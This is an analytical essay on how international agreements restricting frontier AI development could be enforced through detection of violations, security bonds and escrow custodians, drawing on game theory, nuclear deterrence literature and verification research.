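Still, the comparison with debt is imperfect, because a country in default can buy insurance from someone else, while only the rival can provide the restraint that a defector loses. Once the rival resumes its own training, the defector again faces the danger that led it to sign. It would escape this part of L only if its lead were large enough to stop the rival. Bulow and Rogoff's direct sanctions have the same limit, since a state that has become strong enough can resist them.

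### Is a decisive advantage possible?

How high q could go depends partly on whether AI can defeat nuclear deterrence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. It would have to bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, because otherwise other states could keep up with their own projects, and it would have to undermine a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

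They add that gradual progress could be enough if one state developed superintelligence unimpeded, but they consider this unlikely because others would compete or interfere. An agreement to limit AI could make it more likely, because a defector is unimpeded as long as the other members comply and don't notice the violation. Gradual progress could therefore still produce a decisive lead if the defection stayed hidden long enough.

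James Fearon, whose signalling games Patell and Guest adapted, thinks that even very advanced AI would leave nuclear deterrence in place. In his chapter for the RAND collection, he argues that AI would not enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against its weapons. Both tasks are enormously complex, and nobody can test them under real conditions. The nuclear power can also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade it.

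Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani take a similar view. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy described nuclear deterrence as a key check on states far ahead in technology. The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, summarised their argument that dominance would be a massive gamble even with a first strike that was 95% effective. Such a strike on an arsenal of 400 warheads, for instance, would leave 20. According to Patell and Guest, Coates also concludes in a forthcoming paper that a decisive advantage is unlikely, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

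Others think AI could meet those conditions. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm its rivals without devastating retaliation, which none has been able to do for decades. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also by Pimpale, sets a demanding standard for such a strike: the attacker would have to disable every other state's arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

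Much of the argument depends on whether an attacker could find the weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence work may make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises the possibility that AI could pinpoint every mobile launcher. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought that also expects cyberattacks will be able to disable retaliation completely. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom that paper quotes, thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if progress becomes fast enough.

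The sceptics seem to have the better case when the defender has warning, because an attacker would have to get an untested operation almost entirely right the first time, while the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. But the defender must also adapt quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, whose construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The class is meant to serve until late in the century. Decoys are quicker to build than submarines, but a defender might not know what it needed protection against. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could leave states dangerously vulnerable until they adapt.

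The advantage may also be temporary. Suppose a defector can resist all penalties for three years, after which its rivals catch up and collect in full. With the example's discount factor of about 0.81, a penalty three years away counts for just over half as much as an immediate one. The smallest bond in year 0 then rises from 4.5 to about 16. This makes enforcement harder, but much less so than a permanent advantage would.

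But a defector may not need to defeat nuclear deterrence to escape a penalty. Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance, from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its rivals while their nuclear deterrents stayed intact. No government is likely to threaten nuclear war over a $100 billion deposit, so a state with subnuclear dominance might use cyberattacks or economic pressure to get its money back or persuade other countries to drop their sanctions. q could therefore be high even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons.

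### The effect of uncertainty

A government deciding whether to cheat doesn't know q, and this uncertainty restores some of the penalty's deterrent effect. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that Fearon is right and it could never escape the penalty (q = 0), and an even chance that it would escape nine times out of ten (q = 0.9). Its average estimate of q is 0.45, so the bond needed in year 0 is 14.7, much closer to the 4.5 needed when q = 0 than to the 117 needed when q = 0.9. A bond of 20 would deter this government, but not one that was sure q was 0.9.

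Uncertainty can also calm the state that fears falling behind. Patell and Guest note that it may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether its rival is on track to win one, and whether the rival would use it to threaten its survival. If it puts the chances of these at 30%, 50% and 50%, it sees an overall risk of 7.5%. In the earlier example, B holds back as long as the risk is 15% or less, so even a modest signal of restraint from its rival might be enough to keep B from acting.

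Governments' beliefs may matter more than the facts. Mueller makes this point about preventive attacks, which a state might launch because it wrongly thinks its rival is about to win a decisive advantage. With penalties, the danger is that a potential cheater overestimates its own chance of escaping them. Such a government will defect, and although it may then lose the whole bond, the agreement will already have failed.

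Even nuclear retaliation deters less as the chance of escaping it rises. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares an AI race with a nuclear standoff in which a first strike succeeds with probability π. The attacker wins V if it succeeds, suffers damage D if it fails and pays a cost I either way. It has reason to strike once V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D)/π

If D is 1,000 and I is negligible, the prize must be worth more than 1,000 when the strike has an even chance of success, but only about 53 when the chance is 95%. Actual leaders would probably be more cautious, since few would weigh a 5% chance of nuclear war like any other risk. The paper also argues that the loser of an AI race would have no second strike, because the winner would dominate it in every domain. D would then have no effect on the choice, but Fearon disputes that the loser would be unable to retaliate.

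The calculation with an average q also uses the same G whether or not the defector escapes. But a defector would be most likely to escape if it had won a decisive advantage, which is also when its gain would be largest. Suppose that cheating in year 0 brings a 1% chance of a decisive advantage worth 1,000, and that a defector with this advantage escapes the penalty entirely. In the other 99% of cases, it gains the usual 10 and faces the usual penalty. The expected gain is then 19.9 instead of 10, and the necessary bond is about 17 instead of 4.5. If the advantage is worth 10,000, the bond has to be about 131.

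A small chance of an enormous prize can therefore outweigh any bond that states would realistically post. This result depends heavily on the probability and value of winning. Nobody can measure either, so officials who wanted to leave an agreement could choose estimates that justified leaving.

Katzke and Futerman give a reason to be sceptical of the largest values. They argue that AI would bring a decisive military advantage only if its capabilities grew extremely rapidly, and that its developer would then be at the greatest risk of losing control of it. If half of these victories ended in a loss of control as bad as dominance was good, the 1% chance of dominance would add nothing to the expected gain, and the bond would fall back to 4.5. But this smaller bond would be enough only if the government believed the risk applied to its own engineers as well as its rival's.

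Reducing a state's chance of winning a decisive advantage is probably more practical than setting a penalty that matches the prize. If early intervention cut that chance from 1% to 0.1%, the bond needed against a prize of 10,000 would fall from about 131 to 17.

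## How soon and how surely must a violation be detected?

Other states can reduce a defector's chance of winning only if they find the violation while they can still undo it. Suppose a secret training run would give its owner an insurmountable lead after nine months, and a rival would need two months to restart its own program. Inspectors then have seven months to find the run and convince their governments that it is real.

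*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites a 1989 US government assessment of how to verify a strategic nuclear arms treaty. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging whether the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Each of these takes up part of the time available to respond. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) similarly calls for warnings that are reliable and that come before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

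The running example sets p, the chance of catching and penalizing a defector, at 0.8 but doesn't specify how long detection takes. Suppose inspectors find a hidden project at a constant average rate of m findings a month and must find it within a window of w months. Their chance of doing so is 1 − e^(−mw). For this to reach 0.8, the average time to discovery can be at most 62% of the window. The limit falls to about a third of the window for 0.95 and about a fifth for 0.99. A p of 0.8 therefore requires an average time to discovery of at most about seven and a half months if the window is a year, and less than two months if it is three months.

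### Why a pause becomes harder to police

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries, one six months behind the other, that agree to pause frontier development while continuing safety research. Initially, 81% of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops and the follower secretly carries on, the follower gains less and less from those ideas as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. Gan treats those 12 months, minus any time the leader needs to restart, as the response window.

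Excluding the cost of monitoring, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival discovers the advance in time, it can restart its own program, and both then get 1.0. The threat to restart is credible because the rival would get only 0.6 by staying paused.

A country that cheats therefore gets 1.0 if its rival catches it in time and 3.2 if not. It does at least as well by complying if

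3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This is the deterrence bound, and it rearranges to m ≥ ξ/w. Here ξ is the natural logarithm of (3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0), or about 0.383, and it measures how tempting a secret advance is. With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032 findings a month. At that minimum rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a violation. The chance of discovery within the window would then be one in three, which is enough to deter a violation because cheating is only moderately more rewarding than complying.

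Monitoring costs each country 27 times m, and neither will join if this exceeds the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause compared with a race. The participation bound is therefore that m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 a month. The two bounds are equal when the window is 6.89 months long. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

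The time available to detect a violation shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, so a secret program that starts a year into the pause has four times as much compute as one that starts on the first day. The frontier hasn't moved in that year, so the later program catches up in less time.

| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Average time to discovery that deters (months) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
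|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, each country would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than keep paying for the inspections, even though the gap between the countries has not narrowed. Gan says the pause in *AI 2040: Plan A* lasts five years, from 2035 to 2040. That is longer than the couple of years Semafor reported and more than three times as long as the agreement lasts in his example.

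This date depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If the cost halves, the critical window falls to 3.45 months and the agreement lasts until month 31.8. By then, the planned 36-month pause would end before a cheater could catch up. If the cost doubles, the countries need a window of 13.8 months and never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart, the agreement ends in month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

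Violations must be detected sooner when the two countries are nearly equal. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the original cost no agreement is possible. If the two countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead, so the agreement can work only if a small lead is not decisive. The agreement lasts until month 12.4 if a cheater needs the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to gain a decisive lead, but it never starts if six months is enough.

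Gan also suggests that both countries commit to the same amount of safety research and verify it, which would make cooperating safer and therefore more valuable. In the example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5.

### How much weight can the dates bear?

Gan chose the inputs and calls the date conditional on them. He took several from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and he says no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and strategic control. The input that matters most for penalties is the payoff from a successful breakout. If it were 4 instead of 3.2, the critical window would be about 12.5 months and the agreement could not start. A decisive strategic advantage would have a payoff much larger than 4, so the example describes a breakout that is worthwhile but far less valuable than that.

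His definition of success is also debatable. He counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. But in his simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field before the follower does. A follower that cared only about finishing first would therefore gain nothing by cheating. But the result matters if the follower could use a temporary lead before the leader recovered.

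Cheating can be deterred in this sense even if it would usually succeed. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% of attempted breakouts succeed, and the agreement holds only because governments that weigh the odds as Gan assumes prefer not to try. To limit the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either is willing to pay for. A government that is reckless, or that values winning more than its rivals think, would therefore probably succeed if it attempted a breakout.

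Gan's game also rules out any punishment after a breakout, and a cheater that is discovered in time loses only the benefits of the pause. If it also forfeited a bond worth 1, or two-thirds of what it gains from cooperating, ξ would fall from 0.383 to 0.247 and the critical window from 6.89 to 4.4 months. With Gan's catch-up times, the agreement could then last until about month 30. A bond can replace monitoring as a deterrent, but it can't stop a state that is willing to lose it. If the countries relied on the bond and cut inspections to the new minimum, 78% of attempted breakouts would succeed.

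### Agreements that only verify

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) reach a fairly optimistic conclusion from a simpler model. They propose adding a tamper-resistant processor to AI chips so that a state can prove how its chips have been used. Some versions would also enforce the rules directly. In an agreement that relies only on verification, the chips report violations but don't prevent them, and the other states respond by ceasing to follow the rules too.

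Aarne and Petrie set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of losing a race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Let U be the value of winning, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and W the chance that the first defector wins if there is no catastrophe. Defecting doesn't pay as long as

U(1 − d)W < 1

With U at 1.5 and d at 10%, the agreement is stable if W is below 0.74. They think quick verification would keep W close to 0.5, because the other side still has unrestricted chips and can resume at once. They expect verification alone to be more stable in most cases than chips that enforce the rules, because if a cheater found a way around the enforcement, the other side's chips would still be restricted.

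The argument works only if governments have time to respond to a violation. Aarne and Petrie accept that an agreement based only on verification becomes unstable and dangerous if governments believe that even a short breach could be decisive. They didn't consider this plausible in April 2025, because with nearly real-time verification a cheater would have to finish its decisive move within perhaps hours. That seems right for chips inside the scheme. But a chip in a hidden data center sends no reports, so detecting a violation there takes as long as other states need to find the building.

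Their formula also gives the reliability that detection needs. If a defector always wins unless it is caught in time, and a timely response makes the race even again, its chance of winning, W, is 1 − p/2, where p is the chance of catching it in time. To deter defection, p has to be above 0.52 if the value of winning, U, is 1.5, and above 0.89 if U is 2. Aarne and Petrie concede that U might be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size. At 10, the government would defect even with an equal chance of winning, so no improvement in detection would help. Their result, like Gan's, therefore requires governments to value dominance only moderately more than the present balance of power. They consider a U of up to 1.5 a reasonable middle position between such a government and one that mostly wants to keep what it has, but a treaty meant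 to survive changes of leadership would be relying heavily on that assumption.

They also point out that a country far enough ahead may see no reason to join. The rivals most likely to want an agreement are therefore near equals, but Gan's results imply that near equals have the least time to respond.

### False alarms

Gan assumes that every finding of a violation is correct. Real inspectors would sometimes accuse a state that had complied, and a large bond makes such mistakes expensive. If a compliant state has a chance f each year of losing its bond B, its expected loss is fB a year, so joining is worthwhile only if fB is less than the yearly gain from the agreement. In the running example, this gain grows much more slowly than the bond needed to deter cheating.

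| Year | Yearly gain | Bond needed to deter | Largest bond worth posting if f = 0.02 | Highest f at which states can agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.5 | 50.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 1.10 | 16.2 | 55.0 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 1.21 | 40.3 | 60.5 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1.33 | 89.4 | 66.6 | 1.5% |

With one wrongful forfeiture every fifty years on average, the agreement is still worthwhile in year 2 but not in year 3, when the states need a bond of 89.4 and an honest state would leave rather than risk more than 66.6. The error rate that honest states can tolerate roughly halves in each later year.

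False alarms also weaken deterrence a little. If a state may lose its bond even when it complies, only the added risk of losing it by cheating deters the state. With p at 0.8 and f at 0.02, the bond needed in year 3 rises from 89.4 to about 92, even if L stays the same.

The states might avoid this limit by demanding stronger proof. Suppose a stricter standard lowers p from 0.8 to 0.6 and f from 0.02 to 0.005. The bond needed in year 3 rises to about 123, but an honest state would accept one of up to 266. A looser standard, with p at 0.9 and f at 0.05, reduces the necessary bond to 78, but an honest state would accept at most 27. For large bonds, then, it may be better to let more violators escape than to punish more innocent states.

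These figures leave out the cost of holding the bond. If that cost is 2% a year, as in the earlier example, and f is 0.02, the largest acceptable bond in year 2 falls from 60.5 to about 30, and the agreement fails a year earlier. The stricter standard no longer prevents failure in year 3, so the escrow would have to pay close to market interest.

### Punishing without being sure

Cartels also have trouble telling whether a member has cheated. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, study firms that have agreed to restrict output but can't see how much their rivals produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats or when demand is weak. If the price drops below a fixed trigger, the firms start a price war of set length and then go back to cooperating.

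In the model's equilibrium no firm cheats, so every price war results from bad luck. The firms know this but have to fight anyway, because cheating would be profitable if they excused low prices. Since every war punishes innocent firms, they have good reason to make wars no longer than deterrence requires.

An AI agreement could use temporary suspensions in the same way, but they deter less than permanent termination. If each false alarm ended the agreement for good and f was 0.1, L in year 0 would fall from 8 to 4, because both states would expect the agreement to collapse soon. A two-year suspension would preserve much more of the agreement's value for honest states, but a defector would lose only about 1.7 of future cooperation. The bond would have to rise from 4.5 to 10.8 to make up the difference.

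Governments also face a political difficulty that firms don't. To keep the threat credible, a government might have to take $100 billion from a state it privately believes to be innocent. Few governments seem likely to do this on purely statistical evidence.

George Downs and David Rocke give another reason for limited punishment in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995). Governments that sign a trade agreement don't know how strongly their own industries will later demand protection. They may therefore prefer penalties high enough to prevent routine cheating but low enough that a government under extreme pressure can break a rule, accept the punishment and remain in the agreement. On this view, the weak enforcement of the postwar trade rules was partly deliberate.

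That reasoning suits trade better than AI. A government can remove a tariff after two years and most of the damage stops. It could promise to delete an illegally trained AI system, but others would struggle to confirm that it had kept no copies. Tolerating an occasional violation could therefore harm the other side far more than it would in trade.

Limited punishment still makes sense as a first step. Weak evidence could lead to an immediate inspection or a temporary shutdown of the suspected site, and the state would forfeit its bond only after the violation was proven. An honest state would then lose only a few days of computing if inspectors made a mistake. But this process takes time, and a cheating state would try to delay the second step as long as possible.

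### What inspectors could find today

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states could not verify a general limit on what data centers compute with the tools then available, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could spread a training run over many small sites. If G doubles every year, it grows 32-fold in those five years.

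Violations are easier to detect at known data centers. Training a large model makes power consumption rise and fall about once a second, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could pick this up. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96% of runs in five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Against the best concealment they found, it still detected at least 87% of runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, an operator hiding its training needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

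A day is far shorter than Gan's window of 6.89 months, so speed may not be the main problem at metered sites. But the power data came from a simulation, because the paper had no measurements from a real facility. The method also detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself, and the paper warns that some ordinary work, such as running finished models on large batches of requests, could have a similar rhythm.

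Even the low false-alarm rate would be far too high for an alarm alone to trigger a forfeiture. If inspectors ran a one-day test every day at each of 100 honest data centers in one country, they could expect about 36 false alarms a year from chance alone. To keep f at 0.02, follow-up inspections would have to wrongly confirm no more than about one in 1,800 of these alarms. A power meter is therefore useful for deciding where to send inspectors, but they would need much stronger evidence before anyone lost a deposit.

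Hidden data centers are harder to detect. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into preventing monitored sites from breaking the rules, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. They say inspectors could find most sites with the equivalent of at least about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if the sites were not deliberately concealed. A site that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, while one with 100 H100s would fit in a shipping container. In the test they cite, a program for classifying satellite images recognised every data center above 10 megawatts and missed every one below.

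Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They estimate that about a million of the world's 20 million advanced AI chips may remain unaccounted for after a thorough search of ownership records. The 10,000 figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

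What such a site could do depends on the agreement's limit. The four proposals in their survey that cap a single training run set the cap between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. If H100s run at about 40% of their peak speed, 10,000 of them would take around three days to reach the lowest cap and a month to reach 10^25. Reaching 10^27 would take about eight years, or ten months with 100,000 H100s. A hidden site could therefore break a strict limit before anyone had time to respond, although the system it produced would be less powerful than one that broke a looser limit.

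Several methods together could do better than any one of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests combining satellite and infrared images with supplier documents and inspections of suspicious sites. It also suggests checking the design of facilities for places where something could be hidden, as nuclear inspectors do. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of finding a site in time, the chance that at least one would succeed is 78%, close to the p of 0.8 in the running example. But false alarms would also add up, and a skilled cheater would try to defeat all three methods at once.

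Searching for unusual power use could miss a large hidden site if a state powers it without the public grid. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply power on that scale. Spies, whistleblowers and interviews with staff could add confidence that no such site exists, and Scher and Thiergart rate these methods as highly feasible within a year.

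According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), international nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a state's diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. No published study gives a comparable figure for all the ways of breaking an AI agreement, and an average would mislead because a state would choose the way least likely to be detected. If inspectors caught 99% of violations at metered sites but only 30% at hidden ones, the detection probability p would in effect be 0.3, and the bond needed in year 3 would be about 256 instead of 89.4.

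Better algorithms will make the search harder, since they reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous system, which can then fit into a smaller site. Some proposals would therefore restrict research as well as training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such restrictions, including several for finding covert projects, but ranks them by an informal assessment of costs and benefits. Until someone tests these methods against people trying to hide, negotiators will have to guess p for research, and if they guess too high, the bond will be too small.

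## What would a bond or escrow account between states look like?

Governments have long exchanged hostages to secure agreements. In China between 771 and 256 BC, pairs of states exchanged "hostage sons", usually princes, so that each had something to lose if it broke its word, according to Forking Paths' *The Hannibal Directive and the Dark Politics of Hostages*. The economist Schelling argues in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960) that modern states could learn from such devices where there is neither trust nor a court. One of his examples is sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia, which would make an American nuclear attack on Russia almost unthinkable. He adds that the nuclear balance already works this way, because each side leaves its whole population exposed to the other's weapons.

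*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) sets out the simplest version of the theory, in which one party hands over a hostage before the other decides whether to trust it. If detection is certain and the parties have no future dealings, the earlier condition for a bond reduces to B > G. The model implies that an honest party would post a hostage of any size, because it never expects to lose it. Raub finds this implausible, because real hostages are usually limited in value and things can go wrong even when the giver behaves well. For states, false alarms and the cost of holding the bond set a similar limit.

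Kronman (1985), in *Contract Law and the State of Nature*, distinguishes four ways to secure a promise that no court will enforce: hostages, collateral, hand-tying and union. A hostage is worth much more to the giver than to the holder. Collateral, in Kronman's narrower sense of the word, is worth about the same to both. In hand-tying, a party makes its own promise harder to break but gives the other side nothing to hold. Schelling's example is two countries that agree not to use an island for military purposes and then make the island unusable. Union brings the parties' interests together so that neither gains much by cheating. Ancient enemies did this by marrying their children to each other's, as Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*.

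The United States and China could limit their own options by dismantling chip factories, or begin to integrate by running a single frontier laboratory together. They would give up less by posting a deposit, since they would get it back if they complied.

### The trouble with cash

A good hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. Parisi (2017) credits this point to a 1983 article by the economist Oliver Williamson, who illustrated it with an "ugly princess". A besieged king who must give up one of his two daughters sends the less beautiful one, because her captors will be less tempted to keep her.

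Friedman shows in *The Hostage Problem* that a money deposit gives whoever holds it a reason to break the contract. If a buyer puts down a deposit on a delivery of rice, the seller can keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. A deposit from the seller gives the buyer the same temptation. But if the buyer leaves his eldest son with the seller, the seller gains nothing by keeping him.

This matters if two states hold each other's deposits. Suppose the United States and China each give the other $100 billion. A government that defects loses its own $100 billion but keeps its rival's, so its net loss is zero. If each instead hands over something worth $100 billion to itself and only $10 billion to the other, a defector loses $90 billion. Mutual cash deposits remove the profit from seizing the other side's money without cause, as long as the other side can respond in kind, but they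 also remove the penalty for defecting. If a neutral custodian holds the deposits, a defector loses its own and gains nothing from its rival's.

Hostages other than cash are harder to value. Schelling points out that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't dislike her. Friedman describes a case from the 12th-century English civil war. John Marshal promised to surrender a castle to King Stephen if no relief arrived within three days, and gave his second son as a guarantee. He then used the three days to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons. Stephen had overestimated what the boy was worth to his father, and was also unwilling to carry out the threat. Both sides know what $100 billion in cash is worth, and the holder is unlikely to have scruples about keeping it.

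A holder can also use a hostage for extortion, even if the hostage is worthless to the holder. A government holding a Chinese deposit of $100 billion could threaten to keep it unless China made concessions on tariffs or Taiwan. Mutual deposits let China make the same threat, which helps if both sides would suffer about equally. Requiring both governments to sign before either gets its money back doesn't solve the problem, because the one that needs its deposit less urgently can refuse to sign until the other meets its demands. It is therefore safer to have one party hold the deposit and a different party, with no access to it, declare violations.

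### What would each government post?

The United States could not simply post dollars. Most large dollar payments pass through American banks, so Washington could probably freeze its own deposit. US government debt would be worse, because if the custodian cancelled it as a penalty, the United States would owe less.

China has more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves, part of it in US government debt. If China posted that debt as collateral and the custodian cancelled it, the United States would owe less, which would give it a reason to accuse China falsely. Bonds issued by a third country would be better, as long as that country had no say in whether China had broken the agreement.

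Gold may be the best collateral for the United States to post. The government owns about 8,100 tonnes, which earn nothing at home, so it would give up little income by moving some to a foreign vault. China could post gold as well. The two governments would have to agree on how to value the gold, and each would have to add more if the price fell.

Patell and Guest suggest posting things that powerful AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. The United States might send an original copy of its Constitution abroad, and China some of its terracotta warriors. These fit Williamson's description fairly well, since they matter most to their own country and a holder could hardly sell them. But a rival couldn't tell how much the leaders of the day cared about them, and the custodian might be as reluctant to destroy them as Stephen was to kill the boy. The custodian could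 more easily keep them, but that would be a weaker penalty because a later government might negotiate their return.

### Who could hold it?

The custodian has to be neutral and able to withstand pressure from both depositors, and no country seems to meet both requirements. Switzerland and Singapore have the necessary banks and vaults, but they depend on trade with both depositors, and their banks need access to dollars. France and India have nuclear weapons and would be harder to threaten militarily, but France is an American ally and India has a border dispute with China.

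Bribery is also a danger. In one of Schelling's examples, a buyer bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house. The bet should force the seller to accept $16,000, since the buyer would lose money by offering more. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling notes that the buyer could prevent this by betting with many people, because it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation.

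Several custodians could likewise hold a deposit jointly. Suppose four out of five must agree before a depositor gets its assets back. If a defector has a 50% chance of coercing each custodian, independently of the others, its chance of coercing at least four is about 19%, compared with 50% for a single custodian. Lowering q, the chance that a caught defector escapes payment, from 50% to 19% reduces the bond needed in year 3 of the running example from 189 to about 112.

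The same rule makes extortion easier. Any two custodians could block the return of an honest state's deposit, and a rival with a 50% chance of coercing each custodian would have an 81% chance of coercing at least two. If three of the five had to agree, both chances would be 50%. The benefit of having several custodians also depends on how independent they are, and a state strong enough to intimidate Switzerland might well intimidate the other four.

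### Who would declare a violation?

A panel of some kind has to decide whether a state forfeits its deposit, because an accuser who decided alone could take the deposit at will, and an accused state that could block the decision would never lose it. A nine-member panel, for example, could have three members appointed by each government and three neutral members. If the national members always vote for their own side, the accuser needs the support of two neutral members when a finding requires five votes, and all three when it requires six.

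Suppose each neutral member recognises a real violation 90% of the time and wrongly finds a violation in 10% of cases where the state is innocent. If two votes out of three are enough, the panel confirms 97% of real violations and condemns 2.8% of innocent states. If all three must agree, it confirms 73% of real violations and condemns 0.1% of innocent states.

If inspectors still find 80% of violations, the states need a bond of about 92 in year 3 under the two-vote rule. But with one mistaken accusation a year, an honest state would accept a bond of at most 48. If all three neutral members must agree, the states need a bond of about 127, and an honest state would accept one of more than 1,000. So in this example, only the stricter rule works by year 3. But if the same evidence misled all three members, requiring them to agree would give little protection.

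The panel would also need something observable to rule on. Schelling notes that an agreement may have to penalise what others can see, even if that isn't what they want to prevent, and may need somewhat arbitrary limits. For instance, an AI agreement could penalise an unregistered cluster of more than 1,000 advanced chips without requiring proof of what the cluster was for.

Most frontier developers are companies, so the terms must also say what happens if a company breaks the limit without its government's knowledge. A government that loses nothing in such cases can cheat through a cooperative firm, but if it loses the whole deposit, an honest government could forfeit $100 billion because of one reckless executive. A compromise would be to give the government ten days to shut the project down and hand its records to inspectors, and have it forfeit the deposit only if it fails to do so. Ten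 days is short compared with the several-month windows in Gan's model, but still long enough to copy a finished system.

### How much would a violator lose, and who would get it?

A threat to take $100 billion over a late report isn't credible. Schelling observes that a recipient of foreign aid may not believe a threat to end the program, because ending it would hurt both sides so much, whereas a threat of a small cut for each small misuse of funds is believable. He also suggests penalizing preparations for an offense. To stop a man from kicking a dog, one might punish him modestly for each step he takes towards it.

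In an AI agreement, the corresponding steps might be buying unregistered chips, connecting an undeclared building to a power plant or turning inspectors away. A state might lose 1% of its original deposit for the first such offence, with the percentage doubling each time. It would lose 63% after six offences and the rest after the seventh. If the percentage stayed at 1%, a government could treat the penalties as a small fee for preparing to cheat. A completed illegal training run should cost the whole deposit at once, because nobody can reliably undo it.

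The forfeited assets could go to the injured state as compensation. Raub gives the example of an employee who agrees to repay some of the cost of his training if he leaves early, which discourages him from leaving and reduces the employer's loss if he does. But compensation also creates a motive for false accusations. Parisi warns that an employee with too generous a severance deal may find a way to trigger it. If a false accusation has a 2.8% chance of succeeding and success pays $100 billion, it is worth $2.8 billion on average to the accuser.

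Charging the accuser $3 billion whenever the panel rejects its case would be just enough to remove that profit, but a government with a genuine but uncertain case might then decide not to bring it. The assets could instead go to a fund that neither government controls. This removes the financial motive, but a rival may still want the other side to lose $100 billion. Hostage theory is mostly about trading partners, who usually don't want each other to lose money.

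### Agreeing on the penalty before the breach

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules show what can happen when states don't decide what form a penalty will take until after a violation. If a member loses a case and still doesn't comply, the WTO can authorise the injured member to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs. The retaliation can only match the harm that member suffered. If a government gains 30 politically from protecting an industry and does 10 worth of damage abroad, it can face retaliation worth only 10, so it still gains by continuing. Higher tariffs also raise prices for buyers in the retaliating country, and a small country's tariffs may hardly affect a large one.

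The trade economist Robert Lawrence proposed an alternative in *Crimes and Punishments?* (2003). When members negotiate their commitments, they would also name market openings they would grant if later found in breach. The injured side would then gain exports instead of paying more for imports. Industries that would face the new competition would have a reason to press their government to comply.

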